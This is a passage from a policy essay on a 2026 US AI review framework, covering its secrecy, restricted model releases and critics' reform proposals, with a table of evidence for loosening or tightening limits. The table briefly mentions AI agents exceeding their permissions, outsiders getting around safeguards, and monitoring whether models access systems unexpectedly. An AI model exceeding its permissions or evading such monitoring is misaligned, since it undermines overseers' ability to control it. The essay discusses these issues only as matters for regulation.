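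There is also a sensible reason to keep the test itself secret, since publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But the secrecy extends well beyond the test questions. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies got a preview, while open-source developers were mostly left out.

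Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In late June, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that this restricted release lasted two weeks, and also describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without authority from Congress, but a company may decide that complying with an informal request is easier than resisting it.

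Ball calls the result a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the officials who run it. He expects that officials without a standard for approval will refuse every request for general release. This is a serious problem even for people who favour strict limits, because a developer can't gather the evidence that would justify a wider release if it doesn't know what officials want to see.

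Discretion also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the administration could use the choice of partners against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was already suing the government over its designation as a supply-chain risk. No published evidence shows that officials chose partners for political reasons, but outsiders couldn't tell if they had, because there are no published criteria.

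The critics' proposals would keep the sensitive parts of the test secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has long published the technical thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a fixed list of possible decisions, from approval to restriction under a named law, each with written reasons and a right of appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

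De Mooy also wants models to be released by default when the review period ends. That would prevent endless delay, but running out of time doesn't make a model safer. In the running example, a model still has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous after a review finds nothing, so releasing it under light oversight is 7.6 units worse than releasing it under full oversight. The default could instead be release under full oversight, or a continued limited release if the model would be too dangerous to release even with full oversight.

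The Anthropic shutdown supports Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that officials can reverse a release, at least when the model runs on its developer's servers. But customers, De Mooy writes, discovered without warning that the government could switch off a product they depended on. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more hospitals and banks build on a model, which is another reason to settle doubts about its capability at an early stage of release.

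### Evidence that should move a limit

A regulator can tell developers in advance what kinds of evidence it will act on, even if some of the test questions stay secret.

| Subject | Evidence for loosening | Evidence for tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Use during the trial | Logs show realistic opportunities for harm and no serious incident | A serious incident or a near miss |
| Safeguards | Skilled outsiders with enough time fail to get around them | Someone finds a method that others can copy |
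| Capability | Stronger tests, with safeguards off, still find no danger | Better elicitation, retraining or new tools reveal new abilities |
| Reversibility | A drill shows that the developer can cut off access within hours | A thief copies the weights, or the developer plans to publish them |
| Internal use | An outside evaluator confirms that monitoring works | Agents exceed their permissions, or logs are missing |
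| Defences | Software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can find | Important systems remain exposed |

The regulator should loosen only the limit that the evidence concerns. Good results on cybersecurity, for example, don't justify wider access to a model's biological capabilities. A rival's release can also be a reason to loosen a limit, because restricting a model averts less harm when an equally capable one is already available to everyone. But if every developer can cite its rivals' releases, one careless release could end the limits for all of them. The regulator should therefore ask for tests showing that the rival's model has the same dangerous abilities, and consider whether it can restrict that model too.

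Regulators should restrict access faster than they widen it, because a dangerous model can do a lot of damage while officials deliberate. A credible report of stolen weights should stop any further widening the same day, with a full investigation afterwards. The emergency restriction should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator publishes a reason to extend it, so that a false alarm doesn't become a permanent ban.

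The companies that signed the White House accord may soon provide some of the evidence for these decisions. On 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The planned controls include monitoring whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways. A regulator could use the resulting records to set limits on internal use, if the companies shared them.
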